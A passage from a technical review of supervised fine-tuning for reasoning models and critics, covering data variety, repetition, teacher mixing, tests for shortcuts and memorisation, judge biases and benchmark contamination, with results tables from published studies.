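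SFT is a good first stage when the model can't yet produce a usable verdict or tends to agree with whatever it reads. RL is worth adding once the verdicts have a consistent form and several thousand responses have reliable labels, whether from people, an answer key or repeated attempts to finish the solution. RL should reward correct verdicts first and better revisions later. If reliable labels are scarce, they are better used for testing than for RL, and the developer should compare the SFT critic with an untrained reasoning model before choosing either. Before letting the critic interrupt an agent, the developer can run 50 to 100 tasks with and without it to check whether it fixes more runs than it spoils.

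## What variety the data needs

After choosing a teacher and a format, a developer has to decide how varied the examples should be. Published advice on this seems contradictory, largely because the experiments varied different things, and each kind of variety should help with a different change between training and use. In one experiment, 500 maths problems worked as well as 16,000. In another, a few hundred examples repeated many times beat 51,200 new ones, and in a third, new examples beat repeated ones.

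| What varies | Change it should help with |
|---|---|
| Wording of instructions | Reworded requests and new answer formats |
| Problems | Unfamiliar problems of a familiar kind |
| Solutions to each problem | New problems that need the same way of working |
| Solution methods | Problems where the usual method fails |
| Subjects | New subjects |
| Teachers | Prompts where one teacher's habits work badly |
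| Responses and errors (for critics) | Answers from new models, with new mistakes |

### Wording and number of problems

Wording is the easiest thing to vary, since a model can rewrite an instruction and keep the same solution. In their two games, Lin and colleagues found that varied instructions helped students handle renamed commands, while reasoning traces helped with harder instances. A developer who expects both changes therefore needs varied instructions and reasoning traces.

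Yu and colleagues varied the number of maths problems while holding the total number of attempts fixed. In every condition Qwen3-4B made 64,000 attempts, divided evenly among the problems, from 128 at each of 500 problems to four at each of 16,000. The student models trained on the correct attempts. The scores are averages over five maths tests.

| Student | 500 problems × 128 | 2,000 × 32 | 16,000 × 4 |
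|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 28.0 | 27.1 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.8 | 44.4 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9 | 39.3 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29.1 | 29.1 | 28.8 |

Across all six conditions, no student's average varied by more than 1.5 points. The smallest student even did slightly better with fewer problems.

The experiment covers only correct traces from one teacher, and all the tests are maths. The 500 problems were a random sample from a varied collection. If a topic makes up 1% of the collection, the chance that 500 random problems all miss it is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. For a topic that makes up 0.1%, the chance is 61%. So the small set probably covered every common topic. The result suggests that a student needs few problems of each common kind, but it doesn't show that training on a narrower range of problems would be enough.

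### Repeating examples or adding new ones

Ren and colleagues compared their usual eight-pass run on Qwen3-14B-Base with two other schedules, each also 640 updates long. The usual run made eight passes over 20,480 examples in batches of 256. The second schedule made eight passes over 2,560 examples in batches of 32, and the third made one pass over 20,480 examples in batches of 32.

| Distinct examples | Batch size | Passes | Examples processed | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
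|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 256 | 8 | 163,840 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| 2,560 | 32 | 8 | 20,480 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,480 | 32 | 1 | 20,480 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |

The last two schedules process the same number of examples, counting repeats, so they are the fair comparison. Eight passes through the small set beat one pass through the large set by about 13 points on both AIME24 and GPQA. Ren and colleagues also conclude from the top two rows that more diverse data still helps. That is plausible, but the top schedule processed eight times as many examples as the second, so some of its lead may come from the extra computation.

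Repeating the data many more times can also help. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained three base models on long traces covering maths, programming, instruction following and general conversation. Every run used a batch size of one and 51,200 updates. The scores below are averages over AIME24, AIME25 and GPQA, and the last column gives the share of training tokens that Olmo3-7B predicted correctly after training.

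| Passes × examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Token accuracy, Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 75.7 |
| 4 × 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 84.1 |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 92.2 |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 | 98.0 |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 | 100.0 |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 | 100.0 |

The researchers tuned the learning rate for the single-pass run and reused it for all the other runs, so if anything the comparison favours the single pass.

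Much of the advantage of repetition probably came from getting past the early stage of endless responses that Ren and colleagues saw. Olmo3-7B finished only about 24% of its responses within the limit of 30,000 tokens after one pass, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. After one pass, 17.2% of all its responses were right, which is roughly seven in ten of those it finished. The share of finished responses that were right fell to about 44% after 32 passes, presumably because the model was by then also finishing its answers to harder questions.

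Kopiczko and colleagues suggest adding passes over the data until token accuracy stops rising. They found loss on unseen traces a poor guide because it rose while test scores improved. Their rule stops a little late for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, which did best at 96.1% token accuracy and then lost more than half its score. The number of passes needed also depends on the batch size, since a pass with a batch size of one makes 256 times as many updates as a pass with a batch size of 256.

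Adding new examples helped once training had made enough passes through each one. In a separate experiment with maths traces from Qwen3-8B, the best result from 6,400 updates came from 16 passes through 400 examples, with an average of 26.1. With 25,600 updates, 16 passes was again best, this time through 1,600 examples, and the average rose to 35.5. With traces from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase in updates barely changed the best average, which went from 21.6 to 20.8, so more data from a poor teacher may add very little.

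### More solutions to each problem

Comparisons of SFT with RL often use the same problems for both methods but very different numbers of solutions. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on about 17,400 maths problems, with eight attempts at each. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on solutions from either the RL-trained model or Qwen3-14B, and tested all the models on 12 sets of questions outside maths. The base model averaged 33.8 on these and the RL-trained model averaged 43.8.

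With one correct solution per problem from the RL-trained model, SFT scored 38.7. Matching the 39,623 correct attempts in the RL run brought it close to the RL score, and adding 98,641 wrong attempts to match the run's total brought it to 43.7. The same increase in solutions from Qwen3-14B raised the average only from 34.9 to 36.7. So matching the number of attempts closed the gap only when the text came from an RL-trained model. This helps explain why RL students do well, but a developer would still need an RL run.

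Hou and colleagues also checked whether the larger datasets helped only because they required more computation. They kept half, a quarter or an eighth of the attempts at each problem and trained for two, four or eight passes, so that the number of examples processed stayed the same. General reasoning got worse as the number of distinct attempts fell. Three passes through only the correct attempts (118,869 examples processed) also did worse than one pass through all 138,264 attempts.

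This apparent reversal of the repetition results may come from differences between the experiments. Hou and colleagues kept all the problems and removed only solutions, while Kopiczko and colleagues removed whole examples. Hou and colleagues' best text was also written by a model related to the student, so the student may have needed only one pass to learn its form. Kopiczko and colleagues' students still failed to finish most of their answers after one pass. Repetition probably helps more than new solutions until the student can reliably produce a complete trace, after which new solutions help more. Nobody has tested this directly by varying both the number of passes and how close the text is to the student's own.

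Yu and colleagues' result fits this rule, because their students with few problems still had many different solutions to each one. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) also fits the rule. It reports that sampling several answers to each question can enlarge a source at least 16-fold, and that the larger datasets brought significant gains.

### Rare solution methods

More solutions per problem may help because some use unusual methods. Hou and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each training solution, which gave 138 labels, from modular arithmetic to proof by contradiction. A few methods were very common and many were rare. Datasets with more attempts per problem contained more of the rare methods, and students trained on them used rare methods more often on general tests.

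In a more direct test, the researchers trained one student only on solutions that used the most common methods, which together made up 80% of method use. They compared it with a student trained on ordinary data from the same RL-trained model.

| Uses of rare methods | Common methods only | Ordinary data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, all responses | 455 | 550 |
| MMLU-Pro, correct responses | 40 | 108 |
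| MMLU-Pro+, all responses | 431 | 589 |
| MMLU-Pro+, correct responses | 21 | 84 |

The second student used rare methods somewhat more often and succeeded with them much more often. On MMLU-Pro, it succeeded with them 20% of the time, compared with 9% for the other student. This is fairly good evidence that a student can apply a rare method to other subjects.

It is weaker evidence that rare methods account for most of the benefit of larger datasets. The counts don't give the two students' overall accuracy. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so if the researchers labelled the answers to all of them, 68 more correct uses would be only about half a percentage point. Many of the labels, such as "prime numbers" and "percentages", describe topics rather than methods, so a wider set of problems could supply them too.

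Hou and colleagues also prove that SFT can generalise worse than RL in a simple model with one attention layer and one training update. Each training question has $K$ correct answers, each linked to its own clue. One answer is common in the SFT data and the rest are rare. The out-of-distribution test gives only one clue, so only the matching answer is right. RL rewards all $K$ answers equally, and its test error shrinks like $1/K^3$. SFT does as well on answers whose share of the training data is at least $1/\log K$, but it is right at most half the time when the share is $1/K$ or less.

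The condition depends on each method's share, and drawing more samples from the same teacher doesn't change the expected shares. Shares also add up to 1, so at most $\log K$ answers can each have a share of $1/\log K$. The theorem therefore supports balancing the methods in a dataset more than making the dataset larger.

### Mixing teachers

Hou and colleagues also mixed solutions from their two sources, with one correct solution per problem. They report that the best mixture took 70% of its solutions from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B. The right-hand column below is calculated from their individual scores and leaves out MMLU-Pro and the closely related MMLU-Pro+.

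| Share from Qwen3-14B | Average of 12 tests | Average of the other 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| 10% | 38.7 | 43.1 |
| 30% | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| 50% | 35.4 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.3 | 43.3 |
| 90% | 36.7 | 43.8 |
| 100% | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| RL-trained model itself | 43.8 | 44.7 |

MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score roughly 10%. The students with half or more of their data from Qwen3-14B scored between 0.7% and 3.8%, which suggests that they usually failed to give an answer in the expected form. Without those two tests, the best mixture nearly matches RL, and its lead over Qwen3-14B's data alone shrinks from 5.2 points to 2.8. The scores vary with no clear pattern as Qwen3-14B's share changes, which looks like chance variation between single training runs.

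With all 138,264 attempts, the best mixture had only 10% from Qwen3-14B and averaged 44.4. That is 0.6 points above RL, about one standard error of the difference, so the two are effectively tied. With Qwen3-8B-Base as the student, an equal mixture did best, at 42.6 against 42.5 for RL. The best ratio was different in each of the three experiments, so there is no single ratio to recommend. Mixed data did beat the larger model's data alone each time, so a second source is worth testing in a pilot.

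### Subjects and question sources

Some subjects need their own data much more than others. Guha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples from one question source at a time, with answers written by DeepSeek-R1. The model trained on the best maths source averaged 58.8 on maths tests, 45.6 on science and 12.4 on programming. The one trained on the best programming source averaged 47.9 on maths, 40.7 on science and 27.5 on programming. Of the models trained on science questions, the best averaged 45.3 on science tests, no better than the model trained on maths, although one of the two science tests, JEEBench, also includes maths.

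Maths and science training helped each other in other studies too. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on correct answers to science questions, and its maths average reached 44.6, slightly above the 42.8 from maths training in their main experiment. Maths training transfers less completely to programming. Ren and colleagues' student model scored 55.1 on LiveCodeBench after training on maths traces, compared with 66.9 after training on programming traces. Critique Fine-Tuning worked better with WebInstruct's mixed subjects than with maths-only collections, though the collections differed in other ways.

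Adding sources within a subject is less clearly useful. Guha and colleagues ranked the sources for each subject by how well students did after training on them, and found that using only the best one or two worked better than mixing the best eight or 16. The choice of source mattered a great deal, with programming averages ranging from 7.0 to 27.5. But the larger mixtures included lower-ranked sources, so the comparison changed average quality along with variety. The extra variety didn't make up for the loss of quality, though a mixture of equally good sources might still help.

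### Selecting examples that differ

If useful examples are hard to find among repetitive ones, a program can select for both usefulness and variety. Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *WEASEL*, did this for web agents, which learn from recorded demonstrations of tasks in a browser. A demonstration can have dozens of steps, many of them redundant. From each one the method picks a set $J$ of a fixed size that makes

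$$\sum_{j\in J}\Phi(j)+\lambda\sum_{\substack{i,j\in J\\ i<j}}D(i,j)$$

as large as possible. Here $\Phi(j)$ measures how closely the page at step $j$ matches the goal in meaning. $D(i,j)$ measures how much two steps differ, either in the page or in the agent's response, whichever difference is larger, and $\lambda$ is 1. Checking every possible set would take too long, so the program starts with the best pair and repeatedly adds the step that raises the total most. A second click on a nearly identical page may score well for relevance but adds little difference, so the program tends to leave it out.

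The agents trained on one collection, AgentTrek, and the researchers tested them on websites from other benchmarks. These are success rates on WebArena-Lite.

| Training steps | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Gemma3-4B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| All 52,000 | 10.9 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 at random | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| 10,000 chosen by a language model | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 chosen by WEASEL | 14.5 | 11.5 |

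The test has 165 tasks, so the lead over random selection is nine tasks for Qwen and five for Gemma. The lead was smaller on the larger WebArena test, at 9.5 against 8.1 for Qwen and 5.5 against 4.7 for Gemma. The gain is consistent but modest. Training Qwen took 12 hours instead of 136, but random selection saved just as much time, because the saving comes from using fewer steps and shorter pages.

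The program compares only steps within the same demonstration, so it can remove repetition there but can't balance the websites in the whole collection. Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as encouraging variety across websites. Applying the same formula to several solutions of one maths problem, with $\Phi$ measuring quality and $D$ measuring differences in method, would be a reasonable way to keep rare methods, though nobody in these studies has tried it.

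### Variety for critics

A critic's examples vary in the response as well as the question. The responses should come from several solvers, because some judges lost accuracy on stronger models' answers. The case for also varying the type of error is mostly inference, since the critic studies didn't vary it separately. Different solvers tend to make different mistakes, so using several should provide some of that variety.

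### An illustrative allocation of 20,000 examples

Suppose a manufacturing company wants an assistant for its engineers. They will ask for maths and physics calculations and short Python programs, and they will need answers in set formats. They will phrase their requests in many ways, and new projects will bring new topics. The student is a 14-billion-parameter base model, and the developer can run eight passes through 20,000 examples. This split is illustrative and has not been tested.

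| Part | Problems | Traces for each | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and physics | 2,500 | 4 | 10,000 |
| Programming | 1,500 | 4 | 6,000 |
| Requests with rules on format or length | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| The company's own specialist topics | 500 | 2 | 1,000 |

Maths and physics share one part of the data because training on either seems to help with the other. Programming has its own part because maths traces transfer to it less well. For these two parts, the teacher makes 16 attempts at each problem, 64,000 in all. The developer keeps the correct ones and picks four that use different methods where possible. Each of the four also gets a different wording of the problem, which adds variety in instructions without more examples. Each format request has one trace because the variety that matters there is in the requests. The specialist topics need their own part because a random sample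 of public problems would probably miss them.

Questions for each subject come from the one or two sources that do best in a pilot. One teacher model writes most of the traces, and a second is worth adding only if a mixture does better in a pilot. Eight passes over the full set of 20,000 examples take 625 updates in batches of 256. If the developer could process only 20,000 examples in total, counting repeats, it would be better to make eight passes over 2,500 examples, with every part of the set cut to an eighth of its size, than one pass over the full set.

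The least certain choice is how large each part of the data should be. The developer can check this by training small pilot models, each on data that replaces one part with more of the others. If removing the programming part hardly lowers the programming score, its share of the data would be more useful in other parts.

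## Testing for shortcuts and overfitting

Pilot scores are a good guide to choices like these only if the student learned the task. It may instead have learned a shortcut, a rule that gives correct outputs on the training data without doing the intended task and fails when the data changes. To test for a shortcut, an evaluator changes one feature of the task that the shortcut might depend on and keeps the rest the same.

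### Changing the rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tests for shortcuts by changing a task's rules after training. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B was trained to play General Points, the game of making 24, with the jack, queen and king all worth 10, then tested with them worth 11, 12 and 13. The prompt stated the values each time, so the model had all the information it needed. In a second task, navigating city streets, the model was trained with compass directions such as "north" and tested with relative ones such as "left".

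The researchers gave the model some initial SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each. The scores below are for the changed rules and give the percentage of card games won and the percentage of navigation steps that were right.

| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
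| Card game, cards as an image | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

More SFT clearly did harm. The navigation score of 1.3 is probably lower than random choices among the permitted directions would give, which suggests that the student was still writing compass directions.

The evidence that RL generalises is weaker, at least in the card game, where the gain was about three points. The gain also depended on a checking program that let the model revise its answer. RL improved the score under the changed rule by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one. RL also needed SFT first, because the base model's answers were otherwise too disorganised to earn rewards.

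Testing a student under a changed rule can show that it fails, but not why. The student may have lost the skill, or it may have kept the skill but not followed the new instruction. In the card game, it may also have failed at the arithmetic, because the test included card values above 10 and training did not.

### Rewarding the old rule

Lin and colleagues reproduced the failure in the card game and in Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. They suspected that the students had learned to ignore the instructions because the instructions never varied in training. To test this, they built a false environment, in which the prompt gives new instructions but the scoring program still rewards the old ones. In Sokoban, the prompt specifies the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4, while the program accepts only "up", "down", "left" and "right". A student therefore does as well as usual if it ignores the prompt, and always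 loses if it follows it.

The table gives the share of Sokoban games won by students based on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Student and training data | Normal game | Moves renamed | Moves renamed, old names rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answers only | 0.98 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Qwen, answers with varied instructions | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Llama, answers only | 0.92 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Llama, answers with varied instructions | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
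| Llama, reasoning traces | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

The answer-only Qwen student won 98% of normal games but none with renamed moves. When the program gave credit for the old names, the student won 93%, so it could still solve the puzzles but was using the wrong names for the moves.

Lin and colleagues then used four random words as names for the moves in each training example and explained them in the prompt. After training on these varied names, the Qwen student won 89% of games with renamed moves and none in the false environment, as expected of a model that uses the instructions.

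Intermediate results are harder to interpret. The Llama student trained on reasoning traces won 43% of games with the new names and 32% with the old ones. A game takes several moves, so a student that mixes the two sets of names can lose under both scoring rules. Losing under both therefore doesn't prove that a student can't solve the puzzle.

An easier check is to measure the share of responses that use only the permitted names, whether or not the moves are good. In these experiments, that share started high and fell quickly during SFT. An evaluator can measure it at every checkpoint without building a false environment.

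The explanation doesn't fit every result. In the card game, the answer-only Qwen student's success rate fell from 0.61 to 0.23 when the jack, queen and king became worth 5. If it had still been using the old value of 10, it would have done well when the program rewarded answers based on that value, but it scored 0.01. Llama's results did fit the explanation. Its success rate was 0.71 in the normal game, 0 under the new rule and 0.68 when the program rewarded answers based on the old value.

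Lin and colleagues also chose each student's checkpoint by its average score on the normal game and the changed versions. A developer who doesn't know what will change can't do this, so the published scores are probably higher than the same training would give in practice. Selecting checkpoints this way can't explain the zeros, since it would tend to raise scores. More generally, a false environment can only detect an old rule that the evaluator already suspects.

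### Making the problems harder

A student that reads its instructions may still lack a method that works on harder problems. The next test therefore keeps the instructions familiar and makes the problems harder. The table shows the Qwen students' success rates, with the rule that Chu and colleagues tested in the last column.

| Training data | Sokoban, larger grid | Sokoban, two boxes | Sokoban, both | Cards, values of 14–19 | Five cards | Jack, queen, king worth 11, 12, 13 |
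|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Answers, varied instructions | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Traces | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Traces, varied instructions | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| RL after brief SFT | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.80 |

Varied instructions did not improve performance on the harder puzzles, while reasoning traces helped on all of them except the larger grid with one box. The improvement was largest on puzzles with unfamiliar card values, where the score rose from 0.02 to 0.80.

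The last column complicates Lin and colleagues' claim that varied instructions resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. Varied instructions may well resolve the failure on the navigation task, though nobody tested that here. On the original card rule, they raised the success rate only from 0.06 to 0.07, while traces alone raised it to 0.86. When the new card values stayed within the familiar range (all three worth 5), varied instructions raised the success rate from 0.23 to 0.71. So the original card test seems to have combined an ignored instruction with arithmetic on unfamiliar numbers.

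SFT's apparent lead over RL in the table shows that SFT can pass on what a model has learned through RL, not that a developer can do without RL. The SFT traces came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained with RL on each game. They then sampled 16 responses to each problem from that model and kept the correct ones. For models that read images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also proposes narrowing the gap through the data, by filtering the SFT examples.

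Comparing students trained on different data, as the table does, is more informative than measuring how far one student's score drops on harder problems, because a student may score low only because its method, though sound, has reached its limit.

### Altering the training problems

An evaluator can test whether a student has memorised the answers to particular training problems by altering each problem slightly. Changed rules and harder problems don't reveal this. If the floor in the carpet problem is changed from 11 by 15 feet to 12 by 15, the right answer goes from 149 to 164 square feet, and a student that still gives 149 has probably memorised the old answer.

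Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, turn this idea into a score. They use puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Each person makes a statement, and the solver has to work out who is which. The memorisation score is

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{Acc} \times (1 - \text{CR}) = \frac{\text{solved} - \text{still solved after the change}}{\text{all puzzles}}$$

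where Acc is the share of original puzzles that the model solves and CR (the consistency ratio) is the share of those that it still solves after the change. Suppose a student solves 900 of 1,000 training puzzles, and 400 of those after a change. Acc is 0.9, CR is 0.44, and the score is 0.5.

The score has to be read together with accuracy, because a student that solves nothing scores zero. A lucky guess on an original puzzle also counts as memorisation, but an eight-person puzzle has 256 possible answers, so luck has little effect on the score.

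Xie and colleagues tested models on altered puzzles. In some, a program replaced a statement, or part of one, so that the solution changed. In others, only the language changed, for example through unusual names or a different order of statements. After fine-tuning on puzzles with eight people, models had memorisation scores of around 50% on their training puzzles. They performed better when the language changed than when the logic changed.

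The exception was a version in which knights lie and knaves tell the truth. The models solved almost none of these puzzles, and Llama3-8B's memorisation score reached about 80%. That score probably overstates how much it had memorised. Knights told the truth in every training puzzle, so a student could fail the reversed version by ignoring the definition, as the Sokoban students ignored the names of the moves. A useful control is to calculate the same score on puzzles the student has never seen. Ignoring the definition would raise the score on both sets, but memorising answers would raise it only on the training puzzles.

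Memorisation and real learning can also grow together. Suppose the student in the example had earlier solved only 300 puzzles, and 100 of those after they were altered. Its memorisation score has since risen from 0.2 to 0.5, but it also solves four times as many altered puzzles. Xie and colleagues saw this pattern in Llama3-8B. As training went on, its memorisation score rose, but it failed the altered versions of a smaller share of the puzzles it had solved.

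The models also improved on new puzzles. GPT-4o-mini solved almost no eight-person puzzles before training. After fine-tuning on 10,000 of them, with answers but no reasoning, it solved 52% of new ones and about 90% of puzzles with four or five people. A high memorisation score is therefore a reason to distrust a student's scores on its training problems, but the student may still have learned to solve new ones.

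### Testing what a critic reads

A critic reads a question, one or more responses and often a rubric (a description of what to assess), and it can learn to ignore any of them. Tests for this change one input at a time.

| Change | Sign of a shortcut | What the result can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the response, or its working | The score hardly changes, or the critique still describes a specific error | Whether the critic judges well when it does use the response |
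| Swap the order of two responses | The critic chooses the same position again | Whether a verdict that survives the swap is right |
| Plant an error in a correct solution | The critic gives both versions the same verdict | Whether it would find the errors that models really make |
| Change the rubric | Scores stay the same when the new criterion should change them | Whether the qualities in the rubric naturally go together |
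| Use new questions | Accuracy is lower than on new responses to the training questions | Whether the new questions are simply harder |

#### Removing part of the input

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed parts of the input to reward models, which are critics that output only a score. The scores changed most when they removed all the working from maths solutions and left only the final answer. This is a good sign, since a critic that ignored the working would have given much the same score. The scores changed least when they removed the question.

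They also measured the effect on a practical task. A small Llama model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. The results are averages over four maths tests.

| What the reward model read | Accuracy of the chosen solutions |
|---|---|
| No reward model used | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 35.2 |
| Solution without the question | 32.2 |
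| Question and second half of the solution | 32.2 |
| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6 |
| Solution with a question from another problem | 24.0 |

The reward model kept about 71% of its benefit when the question was removed. Xu and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is consistent, not whether it solves the problem. Most solutions repeat the numbers in the question, so a reward model can often infer the question from the solution. The scores also changed substantially when the researchers changed the numbers in the question but not in the solution, so the model was evidently comparing the two.

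The result with the wrong question is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even a perfect critic would reject all eight solutions, because none of them answers that question. It would have no basis for choosing among them, so accuracy would fall to about the level without a reward model, as it did here.

Removal tests also need a task on which the critic makes a clear difference. With a stronger solver, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, having the critic choose from 16 solutions raised accuracy only from 64.4 to 66.5. Removing the question lowered accuracy only to 66.1, but no deletion could have had much effect when the critic added just 2.1 points.

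A developer can test a critic that writes text by giving it a blank response to critique. If the critic still describes a specific mistake, it has learned what critiques usually contain rather than how to examine a response.

#### Swapping the order

Testing a judge for position bias takes only a second run with the two responses swapped. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. A judge choosing at random would do so in 50%. Some of the summaries may have been about equally good, so it helps to repeat the test and allow "equal" as an answer.

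A trained judge can still have position bias. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) reports that RM-R1 32B, a judge trained to reason before giving its verdict, tended to prefer the second response in three kinds of programming task.

Singh and colleagues show the judge each pair of responses in both orders and count its verdict as accurate only if it is right both times. A judge that always picks the first response scores 50% on ordinary accuracy but 0% on this measure. Random guessing scores 25%, which is the baseline for comparison. The measure can't detect a preference for a feature of the response itself, such as greater length.

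*The Silent Judge* (2025) describes a test for another kind of bias, the influence of irrelevant labels on verdicts. The test labels responses as the work of a human, a language model or an expert, or as dating from 1950 or 2025. The text of each response stays the same, so any consistent change in the verdicts comes from the labels.

#### Planting an error

The evaluator plants an error by changing one step of a correct solution. In the carpet problem, the last line could become "165 − 16 = 159". The critic should approve the original, reject the altered version and name the changed step. The evaluator uses both versions because a critic that rejects everything would otherwise seem to find every planted error.

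In one published test, Xu and colleagues changed the numbers in questions, which made correct solutions wrong. The effect on scores was particularly large for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In a harder version, the wrong response is also the better written one, and the early fine-tuned judges scored below chance on it. Planted errors are often simpler than real ones, so a critic that passes still needs to be tested on real mistakes from current models.

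#### Changing the rubric

Huang and colleagues tested whether two fine-tuned judges, Auto-J and Prometheus, used the criterion in the prompt. They compared each judge's usual prompt with one that asked specifically about factual accuracy, toxicity or safety. On the tests of factual accuracy and toxicity, the specific prompt never raised either judge's accuracy and sometimes lowered it by a few points. Auto-J, for example, identified toxic text with 87.4% accuracy when asked about toxicity and 87.7% with its usual prompt.

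They conclude that the judges had lost the ability to follow such instructions. One exception in their results was a safety test that compares two responses, where the specific prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%. Auto-J evidently used some rubrics and not others, so a developer should test each criterion that matters.

If a rubric has several criteria, an evaluator can also check how closely their scores agree. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open model, found correlations of at least 0.749 between four criteria in a judge's raw scores. The judge may be scoring one general impression, but the scores may also agree because good responses tend to be good in several ways. To reduce the effect of these real differences in quality, the researchers removed the average effects of each prompt and each responding model before comparing the criteria again.

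A new rubric should keep the old output format, because the format alone can greatly change the results. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B checked the same maths solutions with three prompts. Its F1 was 69.0 when it had to name the first bad step, 55.5 when it had to give a single yes or no, and 36.6 when it had to give a decision for every step.

#### Using new questions

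A judge trained on a teacher's explanations can learn the answers to the training questions and then mark any new response to those questions without checking the reasoning. Singh and colleagues tested for this by comparing how well judges marked new responses to training questions with how well they marked responses to new questions. Every judge did worse on the new questions. A test set that reuses training questions therefore makes a judge look better than it is, even if all the responses are new.

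### Contaminated benchmarks

The tests so far assume that the student wasn't trained on the test problems. It is easy to search the SFT data for them, but a base model's pretraining data often isn't available. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the models directly by giving each one the first 60% of a test problem and checking whether it could write the rest word for word.

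| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given only part of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of more than half of them exactly. It also answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was new at the time, Qwen completed no problem exactly and answered only 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that many of the older problems were in Qwen2.5's pretraining data.

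The comparison with Llama matters because the end of a problem is sometimes easy to guess. When given the first 80% of each problem, Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 and 10% of AIME 2025. Giving models less of each problem and testing a second model family both make a false positive less likely.

Contamination may also explain why random rewards in RL improved Qwen's maths scores. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They conclude that random rewards improved MATH-500 scores by helping Qwen recall memorised answers. That is plausible, but the generated problems require long, exact calculations, which makes them a different kind of problem from those in MATH-500. Random rewards might have failed on them even if MATH-500 were not contaminated.

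They also found that Qwen's starting score was misleadingly low because the official chat template, which marks the turns of a conversation, greatly reduced the untrained model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from RL only restored the accuracy the model already had without the template. Evaluators should therefore test the untrained model both with and without the template.

These results weaken much of the evidence from Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, including the gains from Critique Fine-Tuning. Comparing two students trained from the same base model still provides some evidence, because both start with the same memorised problems. But one kind of training might be better at bringing out memorised answers, so the comparison needs to be repeated on newer problems.

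The same problem may affect newer models. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives scores for two models on three years of the AIME contest. Both models came out before the 2026 contest. The scores below are averages over three evaluations.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.7 | 36.7 | 34.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 70.1 | 65.6 | 71.1 |

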